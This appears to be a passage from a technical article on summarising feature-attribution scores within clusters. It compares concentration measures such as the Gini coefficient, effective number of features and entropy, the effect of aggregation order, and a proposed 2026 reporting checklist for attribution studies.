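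Corso and colleagues' experiments provide some evidence for this. They gave each node the mean, maximum, minimum and standard deviation of its neighbours' messages, each with three corrections for the number of neighbours. The error on a benchmark of molecules was 0.188, compared with 0.288 for the best competing network. There was hardly any improvement on two image datasets, where every node has the same number of neighbours. A few aggregates can therefore be useful well before there are n of them, although a network may be better than a person at reading twelve numbers at once.

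### Measuring how much the members differ

The standard deviation is the usual measure of spread. Other measures describe concentration, which is how far a few features account for most of the relevance. A simple one is the largest feature's share of the cluster's absolute total. The effective number of features is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i |r_i|\right)^2}{\sum_i r_i^2}.$$

If m features have the same nonzero score r and all the others score 0, the squared sum of the scores divided by the sum of their squares is $(mr)^2 / (mr^2) = m$. If the m nonzero scores are unequal but have the same sign, the ratio is between 1 and m.

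The Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income, is 0 if all the absolute scores are equal and approaches 1 if a single feature in a large cluster has everything. With the absolute scores sorted from smallest to largest as $c_{(1)}, \dots, c_{(n)}$, it is

$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{c_{(k)}}{\sum_j c_{(j)}} \cdot \frac{n - k + \tfrac{1}{2}}{n}.$$

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
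| Features | 5 | 5 | 40 | 5 | 5 |
| Standard deviation | 0.00 | 1.20 | 0.00 | 1.97 | 1.41 |
| Largest feature's share | 20% | 100% | 2.5% | 29% | 54% |
| Effective number of features | 5.0 | 1.0 | 40.0 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.52 |

All of these distinguish E from A. They also show that B's relevance comes from one feature, which neither its mean nor its median shows.

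Cluster D looks almost homogeneous by its effective number (4.1 out of 5) and Gini coefficient (0.22), because both measures ignore signs and four of its scores are about equally large. Only the standard deviation shows that D is heterogeneous. A concentration measure should therefore accompany the separate positive and negative totals, not replace them.

*Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (2025) calculates an effective number from entropy instead. It converts the absolute Shapley values at each moment of a drive into shares $p_i$ that add up to 1, calculates their entropy $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, and reports $2^H$. This gives 4.3 for D. For E it gives 3.0 instead of 2.5, because entropy gives more weight to small scores. The two versions agree when all nonzero scores are equal.

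Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, tested fifteen measures of concentration against six criteria:

- Moving some relevance from a high-scoring feature to a low-scoring one lowers concentration.
- Multiplying every score by the same number changes nothing.
- Adding the same amount to every score lowers it.
- Duplicating the whole cluster changes nothing.
- Raising one score far enough increases it.
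- Adding features that score zero increases it.

Only the Gini coefficient met all six criteria. The effective number fails on duplication, since it is 5 for A but 10 for ten scores of 0.4. Dividing it by the cluster's size fixes this. The ratio, which wasn't among the fifteen measures, is 1 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.82 for D. It equals $1/(1 + v^2)$, where $v$ is the standard deviation of the absolute scores divided by their mean. It also meets all six criteria if we read a low ratio as high concentration.

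The last criterion may not suit feature clusters. Adding 45 zeros to B raises its Gini coefficient from 0.80 to 0.98, so an overly wide atlas border affects the Gini coefficient as well as the mean. The effective number stays at 1, but splitting B's strong feature into two equal halves raises it to 2. Every measure here therefore depends on how we define the features.

### Ninety per cent of what?

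Another common measure is the number of features needed to reach some share of the total, such as 90%. This number depends heavily on which total we use. D needs four features to reach 90% of its absolute total of 9.0, two to reach 90% of its positive total of 5.0, and one to reach 90% of its sum of 1.0.

Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, found a large gap between net and absolute contributions in language models. The contributions of individual units and attention channels against the predicted token were typically seven times as large as the net contribution. A single prediction depends on between 3,000 and 200,000 of these components when measured against the absolute total, but on dozens when measured against the net.

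Oskin argues that the net is the right choice because most of the opposing contributions come from routine work that the model does whatever it is about to predict. In support, keeping just eight components at a position and switching off the rest still produced the same token, while keeping eight random components never did in 115 attempts. This is good evidence that a few components can be enough, but it doesn't make the net a safe denominator for a cluster. D's largest feature is 260% of D's net, and the percentage would be undefined if the net were zero.

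Counts and shares can also rank two models differently. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares an ordinary language model with one trained to withstand misleading inputs. On one task, 90% of the absolute attribution took 343 features in the ordinary model and 276 in the other, so the second looks more concentrated by count. But the second model had fewer active features, and its 276 made up 23.1% of them, compared with 21.3% for the ordinary model, so it was slightly less concentrated by share. The count is more useful to someone who has to inspect the features, while the share describes how unevenly attribution is spread among them.

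Fixing the number of features in advance can give a fair summary of some layers but a poor one of others. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025), the top 100 features held 75–85% of the absolute attribution in most layers of a language model but only about 30% in the first.

Concentration also isn't evidence that the scores are right. *READ* (2026), which explains models that classify videos, puts half of the absolute attribution in 1.9–2.8% of the video's cells, compared with 6.6–8.6% for a version of LRP. The paper warns against treating this as proof of accuracy. A related measure is the share of selected cells that are next to another selected cell. A map that always highlights the centre of the picture gets a perfect score on this measure, even though it doesn't depend on the video or the model.

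### Concentration in sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a language model's activity into more interpretable features. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) multiply a feature's weights by the model's output weights to get one score for every token in the vocabulary. They then measure how concentrated the scores are to decide which features have a clear meaning. For example, a feature has a clear meaning if it strongly promotes "http", "HTTP" and "https" and little else, but not if it slightly promotes thousands of unrelated tokens.

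The initial set of 23 measures included the Gini coefficient, the share held by the top tokens, the standard deviation divided by the mean, and entropy. Many were highly correlated, so only three were kept. One is the entropy of the 100 highest scores, and the other two measure how similar the top ten tokens are in spelling and in the model's representation. A feature has to pass all three tests, and on average about a quarter of the features in two Gemma-2 models did.

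To check the result, they removed features one at a time and measured the change in the model's raw score for each feature's top token. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for features that passed, depending on the model and layer, and at most 0.13 for features of similar strength that failed all three tests. This supports combining the tests, but doesn't show how much the entropy test contributed. It seems sensible to measure both how concentrated the scores are and whether the top items belong together, because B could pass a test of concentration and still be a badly formed cluster.

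Liu and Deng apply their formulas to the top of a long list, where scores are usually positive, so the formulas need some care with relevance scores, which can be negative. Their Gini formula gives 5.36 for D's signed scores, although the maximum should be 1. Their entropy formula uses an exponential function to turn scores into weights, so D's two scores of −2.0 would together get only about 1% of the weight. Taking absolute values first avoids both problems. Doubling every score also lowers this entropy, so a stronger prediction would appear more concentrated even if every feature kept its share.

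### Similar features can have very different relevance

Features in the same cluster can have very different relevance scores. Researchers usually cluster features by how similar their values are, but relevance also depends on what the network does with those values. The two identical columns with weights of 5 and −4 are perfectly correlated, yet their relevance scores are 5 and −4 when both hold the value 1.

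How much the scores differ can depend on whether training penalises large weights. Many models add such a penalty, often the sum of the squared weights. For the pair above, this penalty would be 25 + 16 = 41, while weights of 0.5 each give the same predictions with a penalty of 0.5. A model trained with this penalty will therefore tend to give both columns the same score. Without it, the training data does not favour equal weights over opposing ones.

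Two filters that detect nearly the same edge can feed later units through weights of opposite sign, so their relevance scores can differ. Even if the clusters fit the activations well, one relevance value may therefore not describe each cluster well. To find out, we have to check the spread of relevance scores within each cluster.

### Splitting a cluster or showing one member

If the spread is large, we can split the cluster. The squared distances of D's scores from their mean add up to 19.44. Splitting D into its three positive scores and its two negative ones, and measuring each score from its own group's mean, reduces this sum to 3.31. Moving the 0.2 to the negative group also gives 3.31, so this sum can't determine which group it belongs in. With three groups, (2.6, 2.2), (0.2) and (−2.0, −2.0), the sum falls to 0.08.

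Splitting a cluster by score always makes the groups look more distinct, even if the scores are pure noise. Suppose a cluster has forty scores that are random errors with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2. Splitting it by sign gives two groups with sums of about 3.2 and −3.2, and the positive group would outrank B. We can guard against this by choosing the split on some of the cases and testing it on the rest.

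If every patient's hippocampus splits differently, we cannot compare the parts across patients, and the parts have no names that a neurologist would recognise.

An alternative is to show a real member of the cluster, such as the medoid, which has the smallest total distance to all the other members. For an odd number of single scores, the medoid is the median, so it has the same faults. D's medoid is the feature with a score of 0.2, the only one in the cluster that hardly matters.

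Medoids are more useful when each item is a whole list of scores. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues, 2019) uses them to summarise the explanations of many predictions. The method takes the absolute value of each score, scales each explanation's scores to sum to 1, groups explanations that rank the features similarly, and reports each group's medoid and number of cases.

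They tested this on artificial data with two features. In half of the cases only the first feature was informative, and in the other half only the second was. The method found a group of 953 cases whose medoid gave the first feature 93% of the importance, and a group of 1,047 whose medoid gave the second 95%. Averaging the two medoids by group size would give the features 47% and 53%, which describes neither group.

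However, one of their two distance measures can place similar explanations further apart than nearly opposite ones. For every pair of features that two explanations rank in opposite orders, it adds the product of the four scores involved. The distance between the nearly opposite explanations (0.93, 0.07) and (0.05, 0.95) is then about 0.003, while the distance between the similar explanations (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) is about 0.058, or about 19 times as large. The method also ignores signs, so it can't distinguish cases where a feature supports the output from cases where it opposes it.

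Grouping doesn't always reveal much. When Ibrahim and colleagues applied the method to a network that recognises poisonous mushrooms, they found three groups, but on average all three shared eight of their ten most important features.

### Averaging over cases loses more

As mentioned earlier, it makes no difference to a mean whether we aggregate over features or over cases first, but it does to a median. The two orders can even contradict each other completely. Take three cases with three features each:

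| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Row median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Case 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Case 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Column median | 1 | 0 | 0 | |

The median of the row medians (one per case) is 1, but the median of the column medians (one per feature) is 0. Researchers who report a median of medians therefore have to say whether they took the row or column medians first.

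The mean avoids this contradiction but hides where the relevance was. Suppose a cluster has two features and a study has two patients:

| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Average over patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same feature in both | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Different features | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (1, 1) |
| One patient only | (2, 2) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |

The overall mean is 1 in every row. In the second row, the effective number of features is 1 for each patient but 2 after averaging, so the average looks homogeneous although neither patient's cluster is. We should therefore calculate concentration for each case before averaging, as *READ* does with its videos. Reporting how much the cluster's sum varies between patients would also distinguish the last row from the others.

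The average of several explanations can even match none of them. In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, Bensmail (2025) trained 10,000 simple models to distinguish tumours from healthy tissue, varying the penalty on large weights. The most and least penalised models differed in accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points but ranked different genes highest. The gene HMGCS2 was in the top 50 in 73 of 100 data splits for strongly penalised models and in none for weakly penalised ones.

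Bensmail then simulated 50 researchers who each average the explanations of several models and report the top 50 genes. HMGCS2 appeared in none of their lists. Forty-three of the lists combined genes from both kinds of model more fully than any of the individual models that had been averaged. Bensmail suggests reporting the largest share of the list that occurs together in one model. The same check would work for explanations averaged over patients. If the top features never appear together in any patient, the average doesn't describe a typical patient.

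### What the 2026 reporting checklist asks for

In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a checklist of ten items for studies that use feature attribution. The first three define the question by specifying the model and output being explained, the features and how the study groups them, and the baseline for comparison. Four more cover the method, including how it treats absent features, which mathematical properties it has, and how large its approximation errors are. The last three cover evidence: a test of whether the scores depend on what the model learned, at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability, and a list of known failures that could apply.

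Two items touch on aggregation. One covers whether an attribution describes a single input or combines several. The other covers how features are grouped and any processing before display, such as taking absolute values, normalising, thresholding or aggregating. Sarpong and Commey point out that scores for pixels, words and larger groups aren't comparable unless readers know how the study formed the groups.

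A study could satisfy the checklist's literal wording by stating that it aggregated signed scores within atlas regions, without saying whether it used the sum or the mean. The checklist's stated aim is to let other researchers reproduce the attribution, which implies giving the formula. But a reproducible value can still misrepresent a cluster. The checklist has no item for cluster sizes, the order of aggregation over features and cases, or any measure of spread. Its table of failure modes omits cancellation and dilution by zeros, and neither of its two worked examples groups features.

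Sarpong and Commey present the checklist as a proposal, not an agreed standard, so others can add to it. The missing information can fit on one line, as it does for D: 5 features, sum 1.0 (5.0 for, 4.0 against), effective number 4.1.
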